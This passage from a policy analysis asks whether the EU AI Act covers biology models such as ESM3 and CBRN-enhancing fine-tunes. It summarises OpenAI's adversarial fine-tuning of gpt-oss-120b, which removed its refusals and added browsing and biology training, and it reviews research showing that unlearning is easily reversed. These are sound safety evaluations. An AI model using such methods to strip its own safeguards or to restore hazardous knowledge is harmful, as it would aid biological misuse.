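Qureshi and colleagues take the mentions of biological sequences in Annex XIII and CBRN risks in Recital 110 as signs that the legislators had biological risks in mind. That is a fair reading, but both provisions concern models that are already general-purpose. A language model that also processes DNA sequences would satisfy the Annex XIII criterion, so the criterion would still apply to some models even if the Act excludes ESM3. Recital 99 also counts against classifying ESM3 as general-purpose, because the recital's examples of flexible output are text, audio, images and video.

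Hopkins, a health security adviser at Johns Hopkins University, suggests two ways to count specialised biology models as general-purpose without changing the Act. One is for the Commission to accept protein sequences as a language, since the Guidelines never specify that the language must be human. The Commission's treatment of code as text gives this some support. However, the Commission's reasons for singling out language fit code much better than protein sequences, because a model can use code to build software for almost any field, whereas a protein sequence only describes a protein.

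Hopkins's other suggestion, to use the exception for models that fail the test but are still widely capable, is more promising. ESM3 can generate new proteins, predict their structures, find sequences that fit a given shape and label functions, with little retraining for each task. Epoch AI's *Expanding our analysis of biological AI models* puts ESM3 and Evo 2, a model of DNA, in the same "general-purpose" group as frontier language models, so some specialists already apply the term to biology models.

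Qureshi and colleagues are more pessimistic about the Guidelines. They infer that a model with no human language cannot qualify as general-purpose, since the Commission excludes even a music generator that can sing lyrics. The inference fails because the Commission excludes the music generator for doing too few things, and the exception is meant for models that fail the ordinary test. Still, the word "exceptionally" and the example of physical systems make it doubtful that the Commission would agree to include ESM3.

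Even if ESM3 counted as a general-purpose model, that alone would not put it in the systemic-risk category. The Commission would also have to designate it, and would face the same problem as with the virology model discussed earlier, because ESM3 excels in one field and its largest version used about a tenth of the compute needed for the presumption.

The Act also has a research exemption. Ruiz Serra, Fortuna and colleagues (2026) write in *Artificial Intelligence for Biology*, a report from the Commission's Joint Research Centre, that the exemption leaves models used for scientific research and development largely beyond the Act's reach in practice. Hopkins replies that it covers only models developed solely for research, so it would not protect a commercial product such as ESM3-large. The free version for researchers is more likely to qualify, although supplying a model for free can still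 count as placing it on the market if the supply is part of a commercial activity.

Qureshi and colleagues want the Commission to interpret "generality" broadly, designate ESM3 and revise the Guidelines, perhaps by adding a test for breadth within a specialised field. The Commission could revise the Guidelines on its own. Hopkins prefers general guidance to decisions on individual models, because case-by-case decisions would leave models unregulated if nobody brought them to the AI Office. A more robust solution would be to amend Article 51 so that the Commission could designate a model under Annex XIII even if it was not general-purpose, but that would require a full legislative process.

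### Did the legislators mean to leave narrow tools out?

Defenders of the present boundary can argue that legislators chose it deliberately. General-purpose models get their own chapter because companies build them into many other products and need information from the original developer. A protein model mostly serves specialists, who can judge its results themselves. On this view, biosecurity law should deal with dangerous specialised tools.

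The history of American policy supports this reading. A 2023 executive order required safety reporting for models trained mainly on biological data at a compute threshold a thousand times lower than for other models, according to NTI's *Risky Business*. The EU adopted the AI Act the following year without any such rule, although the idea was well known by then. The US government has since revoked the order, as Elcano Royal Institute's *Risk without borders* notes. Compute may also be a poor basis for regulating these tools, because how well it predicts what they can do is an open question, according to GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools*.

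The claim that other law covers narrow tools is much weaker. The European Commission's proposed regulation, the *European Biotech Act* (2025), would target misuse of biotechnology products such as the synthetic DNA of dangerous pathogens, because national screening rules differ or do not exist. White & Case's *EU Biotech Act*, a law firm's summary, adds that the proposal covers benchtop machines for making DNA and would create an advisory group to monitor biosecurity risks, including those from AI models. Screening could stop an attacker who had designed something dangerous and needed to order it, but it would not require the developer of a protein model to test the model before release. The European Parliamentary Research Service (2026) still listed the Act as a proposal in April.

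Export controls leave a similar gap. Qureshi and colleagues point out that the EU's rules on dual-use goods, which have both civilian and military uses, cover some biotechnology but do not list the weights of biological models. Listing them would mainly restrict transfers out of the EU, so it would do little about misuse within the EU.

The defenders are probably right about what the Act means. Ruiz Serra and colleagues likewise conclude that risk assessments by developers of biological tools currently fall outside it. But the defenders' argument depends on other laws to deal with the danger, and those laws mostly regulate materials and equipment.

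### A language model that loses its other skills

Fine-tuning can damage a model's existing skills, because the new training changes weights that those skills depended on. Researchers call this catastrophic forgetting. Suppose a company trains a chatbot so heavily on virology and toxicology that its CBRN ability rises but it can no longer program, translate or hold an ordinary conversation.

The Commission's test would still suggest that the model is general-purpose, since fine-tuning never lowers a model's compute and the model still produces text. The company would have to rely on the exception for models that lack breadth. The wording of Article 3(63) supports this argument, because it defines a general-purpose model as one that "displays" generality and "is capable" of a wide range of tasks. A model that has lost those abilities no longer fits the definition, even if it has become more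 dangerous.

None of the European Commission's examples is a broad model that someone narrowed later. The closest is a sound-effects generator that can produce speech but cannot keep it consistent during a brief conversation. The Commission treats it as narrow if sound effects are all it does well, but its developer trained it for that purpose.

The company would also need evidence that the model had lost its other skills, and that they were not just hard to bring out. A language model useful for dangerous science would probably keep many of them, because it would have to understand questions, plan in several steps and explain its results, and these abilities carry over to other subjects. A model retrained to produce only biological sequences could more plausibly lose its generality completely. The nearest real case may be OpenAI's GPT-4b micro, which Ruiz Serra and colleagues describe as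 a biology-specific model trained on protein sequences for protein engineering.

A model could leave the systemic-risk category well before it stopped being general-purpose. If "high-impact capabilities" means overall ability, a model falls further behind the most advanced models with every skill it loses, even if its CBRN ability stays the same or improves. If the model was trained with more than 10^25 FLOP, the provider would still have to rebut the presumption that it has high-impact capabilities.

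The lifecycle rule makes narrowing much less useful to an original provider. The virology version would still count as the same model as the general version, which would probably still be on the market. If that model was in the systemic-risk category, the provider would have to assess the new CBRN risk as well. A provider that never released the general version would have a better argument, because only the narrow version would be on the market. The Guidelines do not address that situation.

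The Commission accepts that a downstream modifier can become a provider by significantly changing a model's generality, and removing most of its skills is surely a significant change. But if the resulting model were no longer general-purpose, the modifier would have none of the duties of a general-purpose model provider.

### Hacker and Holweg's case for a strict meaning of "narrow"

Hacker and Holweg would make it much harder to escape the rules by narrowing a model. They object to an example in the Commission's April 2025 draft that treated a model that could only write code as narrow. They argue that code is used in finance, healthcare, defence and critical infrastructure, so a model that writes it for all these sectors performs many different tasks. In their view, generality also depends on how many tasks a model can do within one format and how many fields it affects.

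They would call a model narrow only if it carried out specific tasks within a defined purpose or modality. In coding, that might mean correcting syntax or completing lines in one programming language and domain, and in image generation, only increasing resolution. The final Guidelines drop the coding example but keep the ones on transcription and increasing image resolution, which fit this stricter meaning.

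On Hacker and Holweg's reading, the virology chatbot would remain general-purpose if it could still interpret data, suggest experiments, summarise papers and solve laboratory problems. These are distinct tasks that could be useful in medicine, farming and industry. A company could not avoid a provider's duties just by showing that the model had become bad at unrelated subjects such as poetry and tax law.

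ESM3 is a harder case. It also performs several tasks within one format, and its proteins could be useful in many industries, so the argument about code partly supports Qureshi and colleagues. But Hacker and Holweg rely heavily on code affecting virtually every sector, and far fewer sectors depend on designing new proteins.

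## How much fine-tuning has raised CBRN capability in tests

The case for basing modifiers' duties on risk depends on whether a little further training can make a model much more dangerous. OpenAI ran the most detailed public test of this for biology. Before releasing its gpt-oss models in August 2025, the company fine-tuned the larger one to be as useful as possible for causing biological harm and measured how capable it became.

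### What OpenAI set out to learn

The larger model, gpt-oss-120b, is open-weight, so anyone can download its weights and change them. Developers of such models had usually reported how often the released version refused harmful requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, considered that inadequate because an attacker can train the model to stop refusing or to be better at a dangerous subject. They asked how capable an attacker could make the model, and whether it would then exceed what people could already get from other models.

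OpenAI's researchers imagined an adversary with technical skill, good training software and a computing budget of at least a million dollars, but without the means to build a comparable model from scratch. Acting as that adversary, they first trained the model to comply with unsafe requests, which brought refusals close to zero. They then trained it to search the web and to do better at biology. OpenAI has not released this version.

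They compared the fine-tuned model with three open-weight models of the time, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking, and with a version of OpenAI's closed model o3 that did not refuse. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below "High", the level in its internal risk policy at which a model gives novices meaningful help in creating known biological threats. If the fine-tuned model did no better than o3, OpenAI could argue that it was below High too.

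OpenAI used four main biology tests:

- Tacit Knowledge has multiple-choice questions about things that mostly only practitioners know.
- Gryphon Free Response asks for long answers about the stages of creating a biological threat.
- ProtocolQA asks the model to find the mistake in a published laboratory procedure.
- TroubleshootingBench does the same with procedures that scientists have used themselves and that are not available online.

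Of these, only Gryphon Free Response drew many refusals from the original model. The others mostly resemble ordinary laboratory work. SecureBio, a non-profit that works on biotechnology risks, ran four more tests.

### Scores before and after

Wallace and colleagues present most of their scores as charts. The table takes the numerical scores from a web summary that appears to be machine-written, Papernotes' *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, and the expert baselines from figures OpenAI published. All figures are percentages.

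| Model | Gryphon Free Response | Tacit Knowledge | ProtocolQA | TroubleshootingBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, original | 0.0 | 68.0 | 26.5 | 23.0 |
| Refusals removed | 62.5 | 67.0 | 22.5 | 23.7 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing | 66.9 | 75.4 | 25.6 | 24.6 |
| Refusals removed, with browsing and biology training | 71.5 | 75.7 | 28.2 | 25.7 |
| DeepSeek R1-0528 | 74.4 | 68.7 | 23.8 | 18.4 |
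| Kimi K2 | 66.6 | 74.6 | 15.4 | 18.3 |
| Qwen3 Thinking | 76.8 | 67.8 | 22.1 | 16.7 |
| o3, refusals removed, with browsing | 72.0 | 76.9 | 39.2 | 32.2 |
| Human experts | about 20 | 80 | 54 | 36.4 |

The score on Gryphon Free Response rose from 0 to 71.5, but 62.5 points of that gain came from removing refusals. On the other three tests, the whole process added 7.7, 1.7 and 2.7 points. Biology training, the last step, added 0.3 points on Tacit Knowledge, 4.6 on Gryphon Free Response, 2.6 on ProtocolQA and 1.1 on TroubleshootingBench, which is about half a question on that 52-question test.

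These figures are consistent with Wallace and colleagues' view that most of the improvement in biology came from fewer refusals and from browsing. The one discrepancy is on Tacit Knowledge, where Wallace and colleagues put the fine-tuned model a point ahead of o3, while Papernotes and OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) both put o3 first. The model card covers the release version, which differs slightly from the version in the study.

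On SecureBio's tests, the biology training made even less difference. According to a summary by Papernotes, it changed the score by −0.6 points on a test about human pathogens, +0.3 on molecular biology and −1.7 on a set of advanced research problems. The summary also shows a fall in virology, but those figures do not fit the averages that Wallace and colleagues report, so they are unreliable.

OpenAI made a separate version for cybersecurity, and it hardly improved either. The improvement in biology had come mainly from removing refusals and adding browsing, but the original model never refused the cybersecurity tests and gained little from browsing. The effect of training on cybersecurity itself was within the margin of error.

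### Knowledge, skill and refusals

A model's score can rise because it has learned new facts, because it makes better use of facts it already had, or because it refuses less often. The effect of refusals is the easiest to isolate. If a test counts refusals as wrong answers, then:

S = (1 − r) × A

Here S is the reported score, r is the share of questions the model refuses, and A is its accuracy on the rest. When r is close to 1, as it was for the original model on Gryphon Free Response, S is close to zero however much the model knows. The correction is small for Beam, an open-weight model released in November 2026. In Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), Beam scored 37.9% on advanced biology problems and refused 4.9% of the time, so its accuracy on the questions it answered was 39.8%.

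OpenAI first removed the model's refusals, then measured later gains against that version. This was the right order, because comparing only the original and final versions would make it look as if fine-tuning had added a great deal of knowledge about biological threats, when most of the apparent gain came from removing refusals.

Knowledge is harder to separate from skill, especially when the model can browse. Adding browsing raised the Tacit Knowledge score by 8.4 points, but a model can look up an answer without having learned it. Much of that gain would probably disappear without an internet connection.

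Scores changed least on the two tests of finding mistakes, which depend more on skill. Even after OpenAI added training aimed at this weakness, the model scored 28.2% on ProtocolQA, compared with OpenAI's figure of 42% for the median expert. Wallace and colleagues also tried taking the model's most common answer over many attempts, but this did not help on the tests they tried. That suggests the remaining errors were mostly consistent gaps in ability, since a majority vote would have corrected many random slips.

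OpenAI's evidence on the effect of adding new knowledge is indirect. It had roughly halved the amount of text from several biology-related sources in gpt-oss-120b's pre-training, but not in that of o4-mini, an OpenAI model of similar general ability. With refusals removed from both, the two did about equally well in biology. Wallace and colleagues infer that an attacker might not gain much quickly by giving gpt-oss-120b more biology text. But they accept that further pre-training, which they did not try, could raise its abilities more than their method did, for example if it used the hazardous documents OpenAI had filtered out. A company that trained a model on a very large collection of virology papers would be closer to this untested method.

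### Which of these changes the Act counts

Both new knowledge and better use of existing knowledge are "capabilities" in the ordinary sense of the word. The AI Act describes general-purpose models by the tasks they can competently perform, so an improvement at a task counts whether it comes from learning facts or from reasoning better.

Browsing probably counts as well, even though a provider could object that the information comes from the web. Annex XIII lists access to tools as a factor, and finding the right page, understanding it and applying it to a problem are abilities of the model. OpenAI trained gpt-oss-120b to do these things better.

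Removing refusals changes which requests a model answers rather than what it is able to do. A provider might argue that a model that refuses a whole test lacks the capability being tested, because Article 3(64) refers to capabilities "recorded" in the most advanced models and the recorded score is zero. That reading would reward providers for training models to refuse, and it conflicts with the Code of Practice's rules on testing. If the original model's hidden ability already counted, removing refusals adds nothing to the model's capabilities in the legal sense.

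The definition of high-impact capabilities therefore does not cover the largest change in OpenAI's results. That change would matter under Hacker and Holweg's test, which is whether a modification has increased risk. It could also matter if the Commission considered designating a model because of its "impact", since a model that answers dangerous questions can do more harm than one that declines them.

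### How much compute the training took

Wallace and colleagues do not report how much compute they used, so nobody outside OpenAI can say exactly how the experiment compares with the one-third rule. The figures for the original model give a rough idea. OpenAI put its training run at 2.1 million hours on H100s, a type of Nvidia chip. At half of a peak speed of 989 trillion operations per second, the rate in the Commission's own example, that comes to:

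(2.1 × 10^6 hours) × (3,600 seconds) × (4.9 × 10^14 FLOP per second) ≈ 3.7 × 10^24 FLOP

OpenAI gives the figure in its account of pre-training, so later training and private synthetic data could add to the total. Even so, gpt-oss-120b may well be below 10^25 FLOP and outside the compute presumption. It would then be a real example of the difficult case in the debate over fine-tuning, in which someone fine-tunes a capable model outside the systemic-risk category to be better at biology.

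A third of the original run is about 700,000 chip-hours, or 1.2 × 10^24 FLOP. At an assumed rental price of $2 an hour for an H100, those hours would cost $1.4 million. The imagined adversary's seven-figure budget could cover more than that. OpenAI may have spent far less, and the one-third rule counts arithmetic operations. This kind of training usually performs fewer operations per chip-hour, so it would usually need more chip-hours to reach the threshold. But the example shows that a well-funded modifier could reach it.

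The difference in compute comes from the training method. The specialist fine-tune calculated earlier had the model read 100 million tokens once, which takes very little compute. OpenAI used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks repeatedly and the training software rewards its better attempts. Because the model generates much of its own training text, a small set of tasks can use a great deal of compute. Reflection AI used the same general method to improve Beam's reasoning and coding, running about 10,500 chips for four weeks. That is about seven million chip-hours, more than three times the figure for gpt-oss-120b's training run, and on newer chips. A company that did this to someone else's model could easily become a provider under the one-third rule, whatever subject it was training for.

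How to interpret the small gains also depends on how much compute OpenAI used. If it used a lot, fine-tuning the same model by the same method with less compute would presumably achieve less, which supports the Commission's position. If it used little, an attempt with more compute might achieve more.

### What OpenAI concluded

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that the fine-tuned model did not reach the High level for biological and chemical risk. Wallace and colleagues found that the model was generally the most capable of the open-weight models they tested, but that on most biology tests at least one existing model already scored at or near the level of the original gpt-oss-120b. They expected the release to add slightly to the biological capability that was publicly available, without significantly advancing the frontier. These findings contributed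 to OpenAI's decision to publish the weights.

Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival models, so they probably underestimated what an attacker could do with them. The real difference between gpt-oss-120b and its rivals was therefore probably smaller than the measured one, which strengthens the case for release. Wallace and colleagues also warn against relying only on such comparisons, because a series of releases, each only slightly more capable than the last, could eventually bring open-weight models to a dangerous level.

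METR (2025), a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed the experiment's method under a non-disclosure agreement and made 17 recommendations, six of them urgent. OpenAI at least partly followed all six. For example, it corrected a version of ProtocolQA that had overstated performance and added training more closely related to that test. METR considered ProtocolQA especially important because it was the only one of four biology tests on which o3 had not exceeded the expert baseline.

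METR's main remaining concern was how OpenAI defined High. OpenAI told METR that it had set internal thresholds in advance, but did not disclose them or explain how it had chosen them. Readers can therefore see that the fine-tuned model was weaker than o3 on most tests, but they have to trust OpenAI that o3 itself was below the High threshold. OpenAI also had an interest in the outcome, since it wanted to release the model.

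### Models and modifiers the study does not cover

OpenAI's result weakens the premise of the risk-based view for models that have already had extensive reinforcement learning. Before the experiment, gpt-oss-120b had been trained this way across many subjects, and Wallace and colleagues expected only targeted gains from more of it. A base model with little such training has more room to improve. The same biology training could raise its scores by much more, though perhaps only to the level where gpt-oss-120b started.

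They also describe their training data as relatively small and incomplete in the skills it covered, and the software around the model as simple. Better data or tools might have produced larger gains. OpenAI saw much of its improvement with browsing, and the research that Williams and colleagues cite on cheap improvements to finished models also covers tool use.

The modifier most relevant to EU law is an ordinary company with a legitimate purpose, such as METR's example of a biology start-up that does major retraining and then releases the weights for others to build on. OpenAI did not test this case because such a company might have more resources than the attacker in its definition of the threat. Yet Wallace and colleagues themselves note that fine-tuning for general science could produce dangerous abilities as a by-product. A start-up might also have proprietary laboratory data, biologists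 on staff who could correct the model's mistakes, and a commercial reason to continue for years, none of which were part of OpenAI's experiment.

### Compared with the most advanced models

Because the legal standard is relative, a gain in capability matters only if it brings a model level with the most advanced models. In August 2025, the fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b scored about the same as o3 on average across SecureBio's automated tests, but lower on most of OpenAI's. SecureBio also gave it longer design tasks and had people test it manually. According to OpenAI, SecureBio's overall assessment was that the model remained below o3 in reliability and depth.

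By then o3 was no longer OpenAI's most capable model in this field. OpenAI had treated ChatGPT agent, released in July 2025, as High in biology and chemistry. The fine-tuned model therefore probably fell short of the frontier in biology as well as overall. Even if a court accepted that excelling in one field was enough for the systemic-risk category, it would have had little reason to put the fine-tuned model there.

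Since then, general progress has raised the best open models' scores more than biology training raised gpt-oss-120b's. In 2026, Reflection AI ran three of the same SecureBio tests on 13 open models, without fine-tuning any of them for biology. The table compares the best of these models with the 2025 results from Papernotes. All figures are percentages, and the last column gives SecureBio's reference scores for human experts.

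| Test | Fine-tuned gpt-oss-120b, 2025 | o3, 2025 | Best open model tested in 2026 | Experts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human pathogens | 53.6 | 49.0 | 61.0 (Beam) | 31 |
| Molecular biology | 48.8 | 47.5 | 59.3 (Kimi K3) | 33 |
| Advanced biology problems | 47.9 | 54.8 | 47.9 (Kimi K3) | 14 |

The comparison is approximate because Reflection AI used later releases of all three tests, and its models answered without tools, while the 2025 models could browse the web. If anything, the lack of tools lowered the newer scores. The 2026 column leaves out closed models, but including them could only raise the standard that a fine-tuned model has to meet.

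A company that wants a model with strong biology skills can therefore often do better by choosing a newer base model than by fine-tuning an older one. On the advanced problems, though, the best newer model only matched OpenAI's fine-tuned version. This weakens the case for treating small fine-tunes as the main source of new danger, but it doesn't show that the fine-tuned 2025 model has become safer. All 13 open models, including the unmodified gpt-oss-120b, exceeded the expert reference on human pathogens, so a model can be far from the frontier and still know more than most specialists about the questions on such a test.

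### A trial with people

Test scores do not measure whether a model helps anyone. Reflection AI ran a trial in which 20 people without a scientific education had five hours to write a plan for reconstructing a dangerous virus. Ten used Beam and ten used Kimi K3. An expert graded the plans, and nobody did any laboratory work.

Nine of the ten people using Beam scored zero, as did eight of the ten using Kimi K3. The averages were 0.4 and 6.6, but most of the difference came from one Kimi K3 user who scored 56. Reflection AI concluded that neither model gave novices material help. The trial is weak evidence for that conclusion because it had so few participants and no group working without AI. It does show that a model can score high on a biology test without giving beginners useful help.

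Beam scored slightly higher than Kimi K3 on the test about human pathogens, yet the people who used it in the trial did worse. Some of them may have done badly because Beam declined to help. In a separate test, it refused 64.6% of high-risk biology requests, while Kimi K3 refused at most 35.9%. Anyone who downloads Beam's weights can try to train it to stop refusing, but Reflection AI did not repeat the trial with a version that did not refuse. Unlike OpenAI, it also did not include a version fine-tuned to be more dangerous in its biology and chemistry tests.

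### Chemical, radiological and nuclear topics

OpenAI's finding that the fine-tuned model did not reach High covers both chemical and biological risk, because its policy treats the two as one category. The training included some chemistry, but all the tests OpenAI lists for this category concern biology, so the published results do not show whether the model became better at anything related to chemical weapons.

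Reflection AI tested models' knowledge related to chemical weapons with 408 multiple-choice questions. The models scored between 58.6% and 78.2%, with GLM-5.3 highest and Beam at 62.4%. Guessing would give 25%. The scoring method largely avoids the problem of refusals because it compares the probabilities a model assigns to the four answers instead of asking it to write a reply. But Reflection AI did not compare any model before and after chemistry training. The results show that open models differ considerably in what they know about the subject, but they don't show how far fine-tuning could close the gap between the weakest and the strongest.

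Neither company's study offers any evidence about radiological or nuclear weapons. OpenAI's policy tracked biological and chemical risk, cybersecurity and AI self-improvement. Reflection AI assessed biological weapons, chemical weapons, loss of control and cyber offence. A provider that fine-tuned a model on nuclear engineering could therefore not rely on either study when assessing CBRN risk under the Code of Practice. The biology results would not be a safe substitute. Building a nuclear weapon requires rare materials and large facilities, so a model's knowledge may matter less for nuclear weapons than for biological ones, even if fine-tuning raised its nuclear test scores more than its biology scores.

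## Whether removed CBRN knowledge stays removed

OpenAI's biology training changed gpt-oss-120b's scores only slightly. Removing knowledge can change a model's scores far more, but the loss may be temporary. A provider that relies on removal to keep its model out of the systemic-risk category has to show that the model has lost the capability and that a little more training will not restore it. Most of the evidence concerns biology, and the results differ sharply between unlearning and data filtering.

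### How unlearning works

Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) wrote 4,157 multiple-choice questions for *The WMDP Benchmark* on subjects close to biological, chemical and cyber weapons, leaving out anything sensitive. They also developed Representation Misdirection for Unlearning (RMU), which aims to make a model fail the biology and cybersecurity questions while keeping its other abilities. Researchers still compare other unlearning methods against RMU.

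As a model reads text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, called activations, which the next layer uses. RMU trains the model to produce useless activations when the text is about a hazardous subject. It needs a collection of hazardous text, such as research papers on dangerous pathogens, and a collection of harmless text, for which Li and colleagues used Wikipedia articles. Training then minimises the quantity L:

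L = L_forget + α × L_retain

L_forget = average of ‖h_new(t) − c × u‖² over the hazardous tokens

L_retain = average of ‖h_new(t) − h_old(t)‖² over the harmless tokens

Here h_new(t) is the model's activations for token t at one chosen layer during training, and h_old(t) is the original model's activations for the same token at that layer. The vector u is a fixed random direction, c sets how far the activations move along it, and α sets how much weight the harmless text gets. The forget term pushes the activations for hazardous text towards a large, meaningless value that later layers cannot process. The retain term penalises any change on harmless text. RMU updates only three layers and needs at most a few hundred steps, so it takes almost no compute compared with pre-training.

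The table shows percentage scores for three open-weight models before and after RMU. General knowledge is the average score on MMLU, a widely used exam covering 57 subjects, including virology and college biology.

| Model | Biosecurity | Cybersecurity | General knowledge | Virology | College biology |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 63.7 → 31.2 | 44.0 → 28.2 | 58.1 → 57.1 | 52.4 → 25.9 | 68.1 → 63.2 |
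| Yi-34B | 75.3 → 30.7 | 49.7 → 29.0 | 72.6 → 70.6 | 57.2 → 22.3 | 88.9 → 84.0 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 74.8 → 34.0 | 52.0 → 30.8 | 68.2 → 67.1 | 50.0 → 34.3 | 82.6 → 81.3 |

Guessing gives 25%, so RMU removed more than 80% of each model's above-chance score on biosecurity. General knowledge fell by only one or two points, but the losses were concentrated in related subjects. Two of the three models dropped to about chance on introductory virology, which medical students and vaccine researchers also need.

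Li and colleagues did not try to remove chemical knowledge, because they were unsure that the benefit would outweigh the harm to general ability. Their questions do not cover radiological or nuclear weapons. The experiment therefore supports a claim about biological knowledge but not about the rest of CBRN.

Newer methods have improved on these scores a little. In *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026), the UUE method lowered two models' biology and cybersecurity scores further than RMU did, while preserving slightly more general knowledge. But a model that scores low straight after unlearning may still have the knowledge.

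### Why the knowledge comes back

Li and colleagues checked whether the unlearned models still held hidden knowledge. They tried to read the correct answers from the models' activations and did barely better than chance. They also ran an automated search for prompts that would draw out an answer, but on only one question from each subject. The search succeeded within 50 steps on the original Yi-34B and failed after 2,500 steps on the unlearned version. They took these results as signs that RMU does more than mask knowledge.

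However, when Li and colleagues made another model unlearn cybersecurity and then fine-tuned it on that subject, its performance recovered. They conceded that RMU, which changes only three layers, perhaps "obfuscates knowledge more than unlearns it". They had designed it for companies that keep their weights private, and warned that anyone could easily restore the knowledge in a model with published weights.

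Other researchers have found the same weakness in many unlearning methods. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) reports that several hundred steps of fine-tuning, or fewer, consistently undid existing techniques for making open models resist tampering. In *Open Problems in Machine Unlearning for AI Safety*, Barez, Fu and colleagues (2025) write that even a small amount of training on harmless, unrelated data can quickly restore a model's hazardous knowledge. They argue that this happens because unlearning usually masks a capability and leaves the patterns in the network that produce it largely untouched.

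The finding about harmless data matters legally because companies routinely fine-tune published models for ordinary purposes. A firm adapting a model for customer service could restore some of the pathogen knowledge that unlearning had removed, without intending to or noticing.

### Leaving the knowledge out of the training data

O'Brien and colleagues, from the non-profit EleutherAI, the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, tested whether a model that had never learned the material would resist fine-tuning for longer. They trained several language models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters and 550 billion training tokens. They trained one on all the data and the others on data from which software had removed documents related to biological threats.

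The filter worked in two stages. A program searched for terms taken from 24,453 scientific papers on hazardous biology and passed any document containing at least two of them to a small language model, which classified the content as of concern or not. Filtering took less than 1% of the computation used for training. In the strictest version, O'Brien and colleagues skipped the second stage and discarded every document the term search flagged. These documents made up 8.4% of the main training set and 9.4% of the material used in the final phase.

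The filtered models showed no loss of ability in unrelated subjects, common-sense reasoning or reading comprehension. They scored at about chance on biothreat questions when they had to rate each possible answer separately. They did somewhat better on ordinary multiple-choice questions, where a model can compare the options and guess from their form.

The filtered models also resisted further training on the missing subject for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, more than ten times as much training as models protected by the best post-training methods could resist. Fine-tuning on unrelated text left the filtered models' biothreat scores unchanged but soon undid circuit breaking in other models. Like RMU, circuit breaking scrambles a model's internal processing of hazardous text.

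Three hundred million tokens is only about 0.06% of the models' training data. Under the one-third rule, a modifier could use roughly 600 times as much before becoming a provider. O'Brien and colleagues acknowledge that anyone able to run 100 steps could run thousands more at little extra cost. They expect good data to be the scarcer resource, since the WMDP questions and texts cost more than $200,000 to produce, and a collection of truly dangerous material would be harder to assemble. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues, 2026) estimates that someone who already had suitable data could reverse the filtering for less than $100.

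Even careful filtering of the training data also doesn't prevent a model from using information it is given later. When O'Brien and colleagues gave the models a passage containing the answer, the filtered ones used it about as well as the unfiltered one. A filtered model that can search the web may therefore perform well on subjects removed from its training data. Circuit breaking reduced this ability, and combining it with filtering gave better protection than either alone, but no combination they tried withstood fine-tuning and supplied text together. They point out that when dangerous information is easy to find by searching, a person could find it without the model, so the model may add little.

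The researchers also tried to strengthen the protection by adding false information about biological threats to the training data. This did not help much, and it often raised the models' scores, perhaps because it taught them the style of the questions.

### Trials by AI companies, and newer methods

Anthropic carried out its own filtering experiment on CBRN material. Chen, Tucker and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering*, trained pairs of models from scratch, one on the full data and one on data from which a classifier had removed harmful documents. Accuracy on hazardous questions fell from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing gives 25%, the filtering removed a third of the score above chance:

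(33.7 − 30.8) ÷ (33.7 − 25) ≈ 0.33

Filtering did not significantly lower scores on general knowledge, prose or code. Its effect on CBRN scores was modest, partly because the unfiltered model knew little to begin with. The filtered model kept two-thirds of the unfiltered model's score above chance. One classifier was the best at recognising harmful text in a trial on artificial documents, but when Chen and colleagues added it to the filter for real training data, it gave no benefit and CBRN scores rose slightly. They did not test whether fine-tuning would restore the lost knowledge.

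Companies rarely describe in detail how they filter the training data for their commercial models. OpenAI disclosed that it filtered hazardous biosecurity material from the data for its open-weight models, but Stella Biderman, one of O'Brien's co-authors, told Fortune (2025) that the large developers are "incredibly secretive" about such work. A provider that wanted the Commission to take filtering into account would have to disclose much more about what it removed and how it checked the result.

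Researchers have since looked for ways to make removal last longer. Anthropic's *An off switch for dual-use knowledge in AI models* describes a method, developed with the research company AE Studio, that gives a model a separate module for each sensitive subject. When the model trains on a text about virology, only the virology module learns from it, and developers can later delete that module. In experiments with models of 50 million to 5 billion parameters, deleting a module worked about as well as filtering and was about as hard to reverse by retraining, while ordinary unlearning was easy to reverse. One of the subjects was nuclear physics, which the WMDP questions do not cover. Anthropic has not used the method in any Claude model, and the experiments measured how well the models predicted text rather than how well they performed real tasks.

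In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) filtered the training data and also trained the model during pre-training to do badly on the unwanted subject. They used medical knowledge as a harmless substitute for dangerous knowledge. To match an unfiltered model, their one-billion-parameter model needed more than 20 times as much fine-tuning text as a model protected by filtering alone.

Both methods require the developer to act during pre-training, so a provider cannot apply them to an existing model. The evidence also comes from small models. By the usual rule of thumb, O'Brien and colleagues trained each of theirs with about 2.3 × 10^22 FLOP, which is below even the indicative figure for a general-purpose model and more than 400 times below the systemic-risk threshold. Filtering may work better at larger scale, since the effect grew with model size in Anthropic's experiments with modules, in Rathi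 and Radford's *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* (2026), and in the protein models that Maiwald and colleagues trained. But a provider that relied on this trend for a frontier model would be extrapolating a long way.

### Protein models trained without viruses

Developers of biological models already filter their data. The makers of the DNA model Evo 2 left out the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals, plants and other complex organisms, and EvolutionaryScale removed many viral proteins from the training data for the free version of ESM3. When other researchers fine-tuned Evo 2 on viral genomes, some of its dual-use capabilities improved, but nobody knows how well the model would have done without the filtering.

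Maiwald and colleagues made that comparison for ESM-2, an older family of protein models. They trained versions with 8 million to 3 billion parameters, both with and without viral proteins in the data, and tested them on tasks such as predicting how a mutation changes a protein. The correlation between the predicted and measured effects of mutations in viral proteins rose by 0.196 from the smallest unfiltered model to the largest, but by only 0.071 across the same range of filtered models. The two groups improved equally on other proteins.

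The average hides large differences between viruses. Filtering sharply reduced the largest model's performance on retroviruses, the group that includes HIV, but barely changed it for the family that includes influenza. A provider that reported only an average could claim to have removed a capability that the model still had for some of the viruses that matter most.

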